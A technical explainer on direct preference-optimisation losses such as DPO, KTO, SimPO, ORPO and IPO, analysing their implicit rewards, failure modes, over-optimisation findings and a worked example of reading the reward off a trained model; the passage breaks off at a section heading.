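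Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy. The trainer instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that a policy can't make progress by bluntly raising the reward of a desirable response, because z₀ would rise too. But the trainer treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so z₀ only changes how much each example counts, and the gradient has no term for lowering it.

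KTO replaces DPO's reward with β(log u − z₀), a scaled log-ratio with a baseline. For the best RLHF policy, β log u matches the true reward up to an offset that depends only on the prompt, but the KTO loss has a different minimum. Suppose that 60% of people approve of a response. With z₀ fixed and both weights at 1, the average loss is 0.6 − 0.2σ, where σ stands for σ(β(log u − z₀)). With 90% approval, it is 0.9 − 0.8σ. In both cases, raising the log-ratio always lowers the loss. In DPO, 60% and 90% majorities lead to different finite reward gaps between two responses. In KTO, the log-ratio is limited by competition among responses for probability and by a fading gradient, so its size is not an estimate of how many people approve.

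Replacing σ with log σ would restore that meaning, because the loss would become the ordinary cross-entropy for predicting approval. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tried it, the policy's accuracy fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 9.4 on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

They suggest that noisy labels are part of the reason. DPO gives mislabelled pairs more weight once the model ranks the responses opposite to their labels. The weight in KTO is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which peaks at 0.25 and falls to 0.05 when β(log u − z₀) reaches 3 in either direction, so a response whose label strongly conflicts with the policy has almost no effect. For the same reason, KTO can also ignore hard examples that are correctly labelled.

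KTO matched or beat DPO for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters when both were trained on the same preference data, with each pair split into a desirable and an undesirable response for KTO. In one comparison, the model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of the GSM8K problems, and the one trained with DPO solved 40.0%. A loss can produce results like these without fitting a reward in the Bradley–Terry sense.

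### SimPO: probability per token

DPO's reward and the policy's probabilities can rank two responses in opposite orders. Ethayarajh and colleagues derive a condition under which the best DPO policy writes response B more often than response A even though most labelers prefer A. If 60% of labelers prefer A and β is 0.1, this happens when the reference model makes B more than about 58 times as likely as A. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports a similar mismatch in trained models. After DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

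Under the RLHF objective this is no fault, because the penalty is supposed to preserve some of the reference model's habits. Meng and colleagues regard it as a mismatch between training and use, since the deployed model writes text without consulting the reference. They therefore use the average log-probability as the reward:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y|x), where |y| is the number of tokens

The loss for a pair also subtracts a fixed target margin γ:

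−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − γ )

Dividing log-probability by length can reverse a ranking. For example, a 10-token response with a total log-probability of −10 ranks 22 higher than a 40-token response with −32. But the short response averages −1.0 per token and the long one −0.8, so the long one ranks higher by average. With β at 2, their SimPO rewards are −2.0 and −1.6.

Each additional token lowers the sum, so an unnormalised reward initially favours short responses. When labelers chose the longer response, training would have to inflate its probability to make its reward higher, and Meng and colleagues found that models trained on the sum wrote longer, worse text. DPO has less of this problem because its log-ratio subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which also falls with length. If the reference model gave the two responses log-probabilities of −11 and −34, their log-ratios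 would be 1 and 2.

SimPO's target margin, γ, changes the meaning of the reward gap. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chances that A beats B and that B beats A add up to 1. With γ at 1 and equal rewards, SimPO's formula gives each response a 27% chance of winning, which leaves 46% unassigned. Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call such a term a home advantage, but in SimPO the "home" side is whichever response won, which is unknown before the comparison. If 73% of labelers prefer A, the reward gap that minimizes DPO's loss is 1.0, while the gap that minimizes SimPO's loss with γ at 1 is about 1.64. A SimPO gap therefore overstates the strength of the preference if read as log odds.

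In the team's tests, SimPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and corrects win rates for response length. A Mistral model fine-tuned from its base version had a win rate of 21.5% after SimPO and 15.1% after DPO. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the figures were 32.1% and 26.8%.

### The problem behind a reference-free reward

Meng and colleagues did not derive their reward from a reinforcement learning problem. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply one. They replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus:

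maximise E[r(x, y)] + α H(π), where H(π) = −E[log π(y|x)]

With an entropy bonus of weight α instead of a KL penalty, the best policy is π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x), and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = α log π(y|x) + α log Z(x). The second term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, leaving a DPO-like loss without a reference model. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, so removing the reference amounts to assuming that every response was equally likely to begin with.

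This derivation leads to the sum of the log-probabilities, not to SimPO's average. Çağatan and Akgün say explicitly that the division by length and the target margin are practical additions that don't follow from it. We can construct a different problem that does produce the division by length. If the entropy bonus is also divided by length, so that each response earns −(β/|y|) log π(y|x), and responses receive a further bonus of β/|y|, the best policy's reward has exactly SimPO's form. But we chose this problem to get that result, and we could do the same for any formula that increases with the response's probability, so the problem's existence is only weak support for the formula.

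Çağatan and Akgün ran a better test by optimising the reference-free objective directly, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They combined an explicit reward model with the length-normalised entropy bonus and applied a policy-gradient method to summaries generated by the policy itself. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with reference summaries.

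At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three models soon overoptimised: they scored higher on the reward model while their summaries got worse. Lower rates helped the smallest and largest models. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised even at a rate twenty times lower and never beat its supervised starting point, whereas training with a KL penalty was stable at 10⁻⁶. When the smallest model improved, it improved as much without an entropy bonus. Entropy tended to rise in unstable runs and fall in stable ones. Each configuration ran only once, so the 2.8-billion-parameter model's odd result may be chance.

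The entropy bonus rewards any unlikely response, including gibberish, while a KL penalty penalizes text that the reference model would rarely write. SimPO avoids the worst effects of this bonus because the policy never samples during training. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the target margin substitute for the missing reference model. Meng and colleagues say that a small learning rate and varied data keep the policy close to its starting point in practice. In both explanations, the policy stays sensible partly because of factors outside the reward formula.

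### ORPO: odds and a likelihood term

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, set out to combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Let P(y|x) be the exponential of the average log-probability per token, which is the typical probability the model gives to a token of the response. The loss for a pair is

−log P(y⁺|x) − λ log σ( log [P(y⁺|x) / (1 − P(y⁺|x))] − log [P(y⁻|x) / (1 − P(y⁻|x))] )

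The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. The second term uses the log odds of P in place of DPO's reward. For the two responses in the length example, P is 0.37 and 0.45, and the log odds are −0.54 and −0.20.

The log odds are close to the average log-probability when P is small and rise steeply as P approaches 1. A small change in log P changes the log odds by 1/(1 − P) times as much, which is a factor of 1.6 at P = 0.37 and 10 at P = 0.9. Hong and colleagues describe this factor as amplifying the gradient when the likelihood is low, but the formula shows that it amplifies the gradient more when the likelihood is high.

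They present the second term as a mild penalty on unwanted styles during fine-tuning, not as the solution to a reward-maximisation problem. Their main experiments used λ values between 0.1 and 0.25, so the likelihood term has most of the weight. This term also makes it harder to interpret the log odds as a reward. Even with unlimited data, the minimum of the loss is a compromise between imitating the chosen responses and separating the pairs, so the gap in log odds need not match how often labelers prefer one response. *RainbowPO* (2024), which breaks preference losses into their components, describes the likelihood term as a regulariser, which is the reference model's role in DPO.

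In the table, u is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's.

| Loss | Implicit reward | Reference needed | Underlying optimisation problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β log u | Yes | Reward minus a KL penalty |
| f-DPO | β f′(u) | Yes | Reward minus the chosen f-divergence |
| χPO | β (u + log u) | Yes | Reward minus χ² and KL penalties |
| KTO | β (log u − z₀) | Yes, though a weaker variant omits it | Maximises a modelled human value; its minimum is not the RLHF policy |
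| SimPO | β × average log-probability per token | No | Reward plus an entropy bonus, with length and margin terms added afterwards |
| ORPO | Log odds of the typical token probability | No | None; fine-tuning with a penalty |

### The case for dropping the reward

If a loss can work without being derived from a reward, perhaps DPO doesn't need that derivation either. To explore this, Hu and colleagues ask what a good preference loss should do. They treat DPO, f-DPO and IPO (a variant with a squared loss) as one family of losses that depend on the difference between some increasing function of u⁺ and the same function of u⁻.

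Their first requirement is that training improve the policy where the reference model is poor and leave it unchanged where the reference is already ideal. They call a policy ideal if it writes responses in proportion to how strongly people prefer them. If 73% of labelers prefer A to B, the ideal policy writes A 73% of the time. They prove that, under mild assumptions, no loss in the family can meet this requirement.

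DPO shows why, because its best policy multiplies the reference's odds by the exponential of the reward gap over β. A single β therefore applies the same push to any two prompts with the same gap, wherever the reference starts. Suppose the gap is 1 on two prompts, and the reference writes the preferred response 73% of the time on the first and 27% on the second. With β at 0.5, training brings the second prompt to the ideal 73% but pushes the first to 95%. With β at 10, the first stays near the ideal, at 75%, but the second only reaches 29%.

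Their second requirement is that a large β should return the reference model and a small β the ideal policy. DPO meets the first half, but as β approaches zero, its best policy produces the favourite response every time, while the ideal policy produces it 73% of the time.

Whether these results are defects depends on what the model should do. Writing a response 27% of the time because 27% of labelers preferred it makes sense where people's tastes differ, but less sense where the minority made a mistake. Both results also apply to RLHF with an explicit reward model, which has the same best policy as DPO and, if run perfectly, would also move the first prompt to 95%. The criticism therefore applies to the KL-regularised objective that both methods share. Only the earlier argument, that limits on training break the correspondence between policy and reward, is specific to DPO's derivation.

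Hu and colleagues then proposed a loss that meets their requirements and checked it in simulations. *Explicit Preference Optimization*, an ICML 2025 paper, develops the same approach under the name EXPO. EXPO starts from intuitively appealing penalty terms and never rewrites a reward as a policy. The paper attributes DPO's unwanted behaviour to that rewriting, and reports that EXPO matches or surpasses DPO in experiments.

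Lambert thinks DPO is at its core learning a reward model. The form of the loss supports him, since lowering it means fitting the log-ratio to people's choices, however the formula was derived. A rival loss that trains a better policy doesn't refute this, because a reward model can predict choices well even when the policy attached to it is poor. Hu and colleagues mainly ask whether the fitted reward leads to the policy people should want.

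Lambert's reading also applies to f-DPO, and to χPO as long as the margin isn't clipped, because σ of the margin is still a predicted share of labelers. It fits the other losses less well. SimPO's probabilities don't add up to 1, KTO has no finite target for a given approval rate, and ORPO's likelihood term moves the gap away from what the labelers' choices imply. Their implicit rewards may still rank responses correctly, but the size of a gap can't be trusted on the basis of the loss alone.

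### Supervised fine-tuning

Plain supervised fine-tuning has no preferences at all. It lowers −log π(y|x) on example responses. It can nevertheless be given a reward, because for any reference model and any β,

log π(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r̂(x, y)/β

where r̂ is β times the log-ratio, as in DPO. The first term on the right doesn't change during training. Making the examples more likely is therefore the same as raising their average implicit reward, at the expense of other responses.

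This is an identity, and reading it as a claim about reward requires an assumption about how people wrote the examples. Suppose they write each response with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), for some reward r. Fine-tuning then finds the reward that makes their examples most probable. If π_ref is uniform, this assumption about the writers is the one used in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

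The assumption matters more here than its counterpart in DPO. DPO's loss determines which reference is correct, but the fine-tuning loss contains neither the reference nor β, so fine-tuning produces the same policy whichever reference an analyst later picks. For example, if writers produce A, B and C with probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, and fine-tuning copies them perfectly, C has the highest reward under one of the two reference models in the earlier table and the lowest under the other. Under a uniform reference, the reward rises by 0.49 from A to B and by 0.59 from B to C.

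The examples don't determine the scale of the rewards either. Doubling β doubles every reward and leaves the predicted writing unchanged. In DPO, how often labelers disagree determines the size of the reward gaps, but supervised fine-tuning has no comparisons. How often people write a response may also depend on how easily it comes to mind, so an analyst who treats frequency as reward will count that ease as quality.

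Ethayarajh and colleagues make a related distinction by defining a family of losses that includes DPO and KTO. A loss belongs to the family only if its value is constant whenever the policy and the reference are the same model. In that case every log-ratio is zero, so the implicit reward is the same for every response. A version of supervised fine-tuning that marks examples as good or bad with a special token falls outside the family, because its loss still varies from model to model.

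An experiment by Hong and colleagues shows how far the fine-tuning reward can be from a preference. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen responses from Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. Both rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the chosen ones. Relative to the starting model, the responses labelers had rejected gained a positive implicit reward on average.

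## When the trained model does not match the preferences in the data

According to DPO's derivation, the trained policy should be the one RLHF would have found, and its log-ratios should reproduce the labelers' preferences. This holds if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards, the policy can represent any distribution over responses, and the comparisons cover whatever the policy might write. Ordinary training does not fully meet these conditions, and each unmet condition makes the implicit reward wrong in a different way.

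### Unanimous labels

If 80% of labelers prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model implies a reward margin of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the log-ratios must then differ by 13.9, so training has to multiply the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about a million. A 99% preference requires a margin of 4.6 and a log-ratio gap of 46. A 100% preference requires an infinite margin, because σ approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the rejected response's probability has to fall to zero.

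Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues raised this objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. A larger β shrinks the log-ratio gap when the margin is finite. For a unanimous pair, the margin is infinite, and dividing it by β leaves it infinite, so β, which should keep the policy near the reference, has no effect on where training ends.

Unanimity is common because many datasets have only one label per pair. That label counts as a 100% preference, even if labelers would split 80 to 20 on the pair. With three labelers per pair and the same split, all three would still agree 52% of the time.

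An explicit reward model is trained with the same loss as DPO, so unanimous labels also push its rewards apart without limit. But engineers can regularise the reward model or stop its training early. They then train the policy on a fixed, finite reward, with a KL penalty that still keeps the policy close to the reference model. In DPO the policy itself defines the reward, so pushing the rewards apart also distorts the policy.

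Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the trouble to the step that turns preferences into rewards. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), works with the preference probability itself:

maximise P(y preferred to y′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy and y′ from a fixed distribution μ, the source of the responses that labelers compare. A probability can't exceed 1, so a unanimous preference is worth only slightly more than a 99% one. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, give the equivalent loss. With u again standing for π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), the loss for one labelled pair is

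( log u⁺ − log u⁻ − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1, the target for the log-ratio gap is 5. Training multiplies the odds by about 148 and no further, because overshooting raises the loss. If the labels for a pair split 80 to 20, the opposing labels reduce the gap to 3.

Under IPO's best policy, β log u for every response equals the response's average win rate against μ, plus an offset that depends only on the prompt. The implicit reward is therefore a win rate instead of a log odds, which means it is always finite and doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model.

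The fixed target has a drawback, which *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a chain of preferences. Suppose B is labeled as preferred to A, and C as preferred to B. With a target of 5 for each pair, C's log-ratio ends 10 above A's. Now add a label for C over A. This should strengthen the case for C, but the loss also sets a target of 5 for this pair, so minimizing it reduces the gap between C and A from 10 to 6.7.

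### Distilling an explicit reward

Fisch and colleagues instead bring back the explicit reward model while still avoiding reinforcement learning. Engineers train a reward model r on the preference pairs, then train the policy to reproduce its reward differences:

( [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)] )²

where r̂ is DPO's implicit reward. If the reward model puts two responses 1.39 apart, the log-ratio gap settles at 13.9 for β = 0.1, however many times the pair appears. If the pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimises this loss is the best RLHF policy for r. The pairs need no human labels at this stage, so engineers can use as many as the reward model can score.

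The policy also inherits the reward model's errors. One way to guard against them is to take several plausible reward models and look for the policy whose smallest improvement over the reference, across all of them, is as large as possible. This adds a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the loss.

They tested these methods on Reddit summaries labelled by an "oracle" reward model, so they could score the resulting policies with the true reward. The oracle usually gave longer summaries higher scores. They drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred in anywhere from 20% to 80% of pairs. When that share was half or less, every distilled policy got a higher oracle reward than DPO or IPO, and using an ensemble of five reward models generally worked best. When the data strongly favoured longer summaries, distilling a single reward model worked best.

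The ensemble's success depended on the team knowing what was wrong with the data. They trained each member on pairs with a different length bias. An ensemble built from successive checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. The oracle is also a reward model, so another reward model can learn the pattern in its labels well. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where nobody had added a bias, a Gemini model preferred the ensemble-trained policy to its supervised starting point 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. This small difference suggests that unbounded rewards do limited damage on ordinary data if engineers tune β and stop training in time.

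### A policy that cannot express the reward

Theorem 1 of the DPO paper assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on this assumption, Gopalan describes the ideal as a model that can change each output probability independently. A real network has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible prompts and responses, so changing one probability changes many others.

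*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO selects, from the implicit rewards the network can express, the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, summed over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the network can express the true reward, the weights don't matter, because that reward fits every pair exactly. Otherwise, the weights determine which preferences the policy gets wrong.

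Their counterexample uses three responses with the same rewards as before, 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, and a reference that gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

A: 1, B: exp(θ), C: exp(−θ)

So changing θ can raise B and lower C, or do the reverse, but no value of θ puts both above A. The correct order has both above A, so no value of θ gives the true reward.

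Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and B. Labelers choose B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1. With β at 1, DPO can produce this margin by setting θ to 1. The policy then fits these labels exactly, but C, the best response, has the lowest implicit reward of the three.

| Policy, with β = 1 | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
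| DPO, nearly all comparisons A against B | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons B against C | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward, same one-parameter policy | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1.42 |

In the second row, DPO has made the policy worse than the reference it started from, even though the data are unlimited, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. This result requires some pairs to be more common than others. If the three pairs were equally common, DPO would raise C to about 0.48.

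The RLHF row rests on the generous assumption that the explicit reward model has learned the true reward. A reward model with the same single degree of freedom would have the same error as DPO, and the policy trained on it would inherit that error. The example therefore supports giving the reward more freedom than the policy, which is possible in RLHF but not in DPO.

Gopalan and colleagues add that freedom in AuxDPO, which gives each response in the data a trainable number δ and adds it to the implicit reward inside σ. Without restrictions, these numbers could explain all the labels and leave the policy with nothing to learn, so a penalty confines them to patterns that would not change the best RLHF policy. In the example, θ can only favor B over C or the reverse, so adding the same bonus to both does not affect the best θ, at least for small changes. If both get a δ of 1.5, the policy can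 give A, B and C implicit rewards of 0, −0.5 and 0.5, and the totals match the true rewards exactly. Because the fit is perfect, the result no longer depends on how often each pair appears. The resulting policy, in the third row of the table, moves in the right direction but stops short of the RLHF optimum, because AuxDPO uses an approximation that is accurate only for large β.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many disciplines. The model answered 25.4% correctly before this training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. They write that AuxDPO outperformed the other methods on all three models they tried, though IPO did better in one of the twelve comparisons, with the smaller Llama model. The gains don't show that the limits of the policy caused DPO's lower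 scores, because AuxDPO's two free numbers per pair could also absorb wrong labels that would otherwise have changed the policy.

### Preferences without a consistent reward

Even an unlimited policy can't match preferences that no reward explains. Suppose a third of labelers rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use a cycle with these shares as their main example in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Matching each preference requires a reward gap of log 2, about 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08. But for any reward they add up to 0, because each response's reward is added once and subtracted once.

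If all three pairs are equally common, the DPO loss is lowest when all three responses have equal rewards. The policy then stays the same as the reference policy, and its implicit reward wrongly predicts an even split for every pair. More data doesn't help, and an explicit reward model would do no better.

If the pairs are not equally common, the response that ranks first depends on the sampling. This is clearest in IPO, whose reward is a win rate against responses sampled from μ. If half of those responses are A and a quarter each are B and C, the win rates are 50% for A, 46% for B and 54% for C. C ranks first only because it beats A and A appears most often.

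This can happen even without a cycle. Suppose A beats both rivals 51% of the time, so a majority prefers it to each of them, while B beats C 99% of the time. If μ is uniform, A's average win rate is 51% and B's is 66%, so IPO ranks B first. A would come first only if C made up less than about 2% of the responses. Chen and colleagues prove that for some preferences of this kind, the sampling can put the best response in any position except last. This can also happen with DPO. Dong and colleagues cite a proof that the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count, which is equivalent to ranking them by average win rate.

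Chen and colleagues also find that IPO preserves the ranking under any sampling if preferences grow stronger the further apart two responses are in the ranking. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property. For them, the sampling doesn't affect an unrestricted DPO policy, but it still affects IPO's reward gaps. Under certain conditions, sampling good responses more often widens the gaps between them, which makes the policy less varied.

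This matters most when engineers train in rounds and the current model supplies the next round's responses. Chen and colleagues prove that if updates are aggressive and most responses come from the current model, the model can oscillate indefinitely when preferences are cyclic. When preferences are strongly ordered, it can collapse onto a few responses. They find similar dynamics for DPO, and ranges of settings in which the process converges.

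Dong and colleagues add that whether a cycle affects a reward model depends on which responses the model represents differently. A reward model scores an internal representation of the text, so two responses with the same representation must get the same reward. The team splits the loss above the unavoidable minimum into an embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no reward can reconcile. A richer representation reduces the embedding loss but can expose more cycles and so raise the agreement cost. The same split applies to DPO.

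They conclude that a richer representation can be worse overall, and on real preference data they often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate size. But their split alone can't produce that result. A finer representation allows every reward that a coarser one does, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise as the representation improves. In their three-response cycle, the coarse representation merges A and C, and the best reward is zero everywhere under both the coarse and the finer representation. The rise they measured must come from another limit, such as too little data or an imperfect fit.

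### Responses nobody compared

The DPO loss also leaves open how much probability goes to responses outside the data.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give a minimal case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. There are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one label preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. If the reference gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. So probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C are optimal, but so are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The policy can give nearly all the probability to C, which appears in neither label.

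The example uses conflicting labels for simplicity, but Fisch and colleagues show that unanimous labels have the same effect. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response. A policy then minimises the loss if it gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every chosen response any probability above zero, however small. The remaining probability can go to any responses that were not rejected. β affects how fast training approaches such a policy but not whether the policy minimises the loss. Real networks share parameters across responses, so this result describes what the loss permits, not what training usually produces. Fisch and colleagues argue that a network with billions of parameters, trained on one label per pair, is closer to their assumptions than it first appears.

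They also studied where the probability goes in a toy language model that ignores word order and gives each word a fixed probability. Suppose the vocabulary is four equally likely words, "the", "cat", "sat" and "ran", and the model is trained to prefer "the cat sat" to "the cat ran". The shared words cancel, so training only raises the score of "sat" and lowers that of "ran". Once "sat" has risen by 2 and "ran" has fallen by 2, the probability of "the cat sat" has dropped from 1.6% to 0.9%, while that of "sat sat sat" has risen from 1.6% to 47%. As in likelihood displacement, the chosen response has lost probability, here to a string that repeats the one word distinguishing it from the rejected response.

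Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned a small neural network on one short sequence of actions, then trained it on a single preference for that sequence over another. Here too, DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that stops widening the margin once it reaches 1, all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. A finite target doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses. Distillation offers more protection, since a reward model can score pairs that no labeler has seen, but its scores for unfamiliar text may be wrong.

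### Does the equivalence depend on the reference?

A 2026 paper claims that DPO's equivalence with RLHF has a further hidden condition. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation assumes the best RLHF policy always gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This assumption fails if the reference strongly favours the rejected response, because the KL penalty then preserves part of that habit. In symbols, it requires

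log [π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] > −[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)] / β

for every pair. They state as a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this inequality holds, and that otherwise DPO merely increases the policy's advantage over the reference.

Theorem 1 has no such condition. It holds however bad the reference is, as long as every response has a positive probability. For the best RLHF policy, β times the difference in log-ratios equals the reward gap, whichever response the policy writes more often. Yang and colleagues derive this equation before introducing their assumption, and the equation does not depend on it.

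Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, 80% of labelers prefer the chosen one, and β is 1. The reward gap is log 4, so the best RLHF policy multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by 4, which still leaves the rejected response 250 times as likely. On these labels, DPO minimises its loss at a margin of log 4, which also multiplies the odds by 4, so it gives the same policy even though the inequality fails badly.

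If every label favoured the same response, DPO would increase the margin without limit, whether the reference was good or bad. The weight in DPO's gradient starts at 0.5 for every pair, whatever the reference is, which counts against Yang and colleagues' other argument, that a bad reference makes the gradient small and leaves the policy stuck.

Yang and colleagues are right that a low DPO loss doesn't mean the model usually writes what people prefer. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived much the same condition in their paper on KTO. The complaint applies to the objective that DPO and RLHF share, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's best policy has the same flaw. Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds constraints to the RLHF objective so that its best policy favours the preferred responses. This may well produce better models, but it solves a different optimization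 problem. A smaller β also helps. At 0.1, the same 80% preference multiplies the odds by about a million and makes the chosen response roughly 1,000 times as likely as the rejected one.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, over-optimisation means that a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second, imperfect reward model on the gold model's labels, then tracked the gold score as they optimised against the imperfect model. The gap between the two scores followed regular curves that depended on the optimisation method and the size of the imperfect model.

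DPO has no separate score to exploit, so Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues had to find substitutes for both quantities. They used the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset for real quality, and the KL divergence from the reference for the amount of optimisation. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives some support for the first measure by proving that only a form of win rate respects both people's preferences and how common each response is.

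In one study, researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. With all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence from the reference model up to a point and then fell. Runs with a small β often peaked after only a quarter of the data. Repeated passes can't explain this decline, because training had not yet used any pair twice. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost at once, while the largest was less affected. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than the other losses and was less prone to decline, with little or none in the largest model.

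The curve from the earlier RLHF study fitted the win rates well:

R = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constants a and b differ between settings, and the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls more than they support this particular formula.

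The average implicit reward of the policy's own responses is β times the KL divergence, so for a given β it also rises along the horizontal axis. Implicit reward rising while quality falls resembles over-optimisation in RLHF, but the implicit reward would rise in the same way if the policy drifted from the reference at random. "Over-optimisation" in DPO therefore means that training has moved the policy too far from the reference, whether or not the policy has exploited a particular flaw in a reward.

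The quantities in the training log don't show when win rates start to decline. For DPO and SLiC, the team found little or no correlation between a policy's win rate and the accuracy of its implicit reward on preference pairs, and the loss didn't predict win rate any better. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A fall in the chosen responses' implicit reward wasn't a reliable warning either, because win rates first improved as it fell and declined only later.

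DPO models tend to write longer and longer answers, so the obvious flaw to suspect is a reliance on length. The team measured how much of the variation in log-ratios response length could explain. Length explained more of it in smaller models and in runs that stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, relies on simple features first. Penalising length during training changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

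Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues argue that the decline occurs because the loss leaves the policy free to change on responses that were never compared. Their summarisation experiments fit that explanation but don't rule out others, and the largest model has 6.9 billion parameters. Later theory offers other explanations. In the counterexample of Gopalan and colleagues, the true reward falls even though labelers have compared every response. The stronger penalty in χPO addresses another possible cause, unreliable rewards for responses that the data barely cover. If the decline instead occurs because the policy can't express the reward, a stronger penalty only limits the damage, because DPO in the counterexample moves the policy in the wrong direction at every value of β.

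## How to read the reward off a trained model

None of these failures stops anyone from computing the implicit reward of a finished model, since any two models that give probabilities to the same text define one. The computation involves no training and no text generation:

1. Choose the two models: the policy and the reference model from its DPO loss.
2. Run the prompt and the response through each model, and record the log-probability it gives to every token of the response.
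3. At each token, subtract the reference model's log-probability from the policy's.
4. Add up these differences over the whole response.
5. Multiply the total by β.

A single forward pass through a language model gives the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing text, so scoring a pair of responses takes four passes, one for each response through the trained model and the reference model. The arithmetic is easy, but mistakes are hard to notice because the wrong reference model or a differently formatted prompt will also produce a plausible-looking number.

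### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the two responses are "It is Canberra." and "It is Sydney." Each response ends with the marker a model produces when it finishes.

| Token | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
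| Full stop after "Canberra" | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| End marker after "Canberra." | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.05 | −1.79 |
| Full stop after "Sydney" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| End marker after "Sydney." | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.18 |

The log-ratios add up to 0.61 for the Canberra answer and −1.78 for the Sydney answer. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.06 and −0.18. With a gap of 0.24, the predicted chance that a labeler chooses Canberra is 56%. The opening "It is" adds the same amount to both totals, so it cancels. Nearly all of the gap comes from the city names.

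Training has multiplied the odds of the Canberra answer against the Sydney answer by about 11, which is only a weak preference when β is 0.1.

### Finding the right reference

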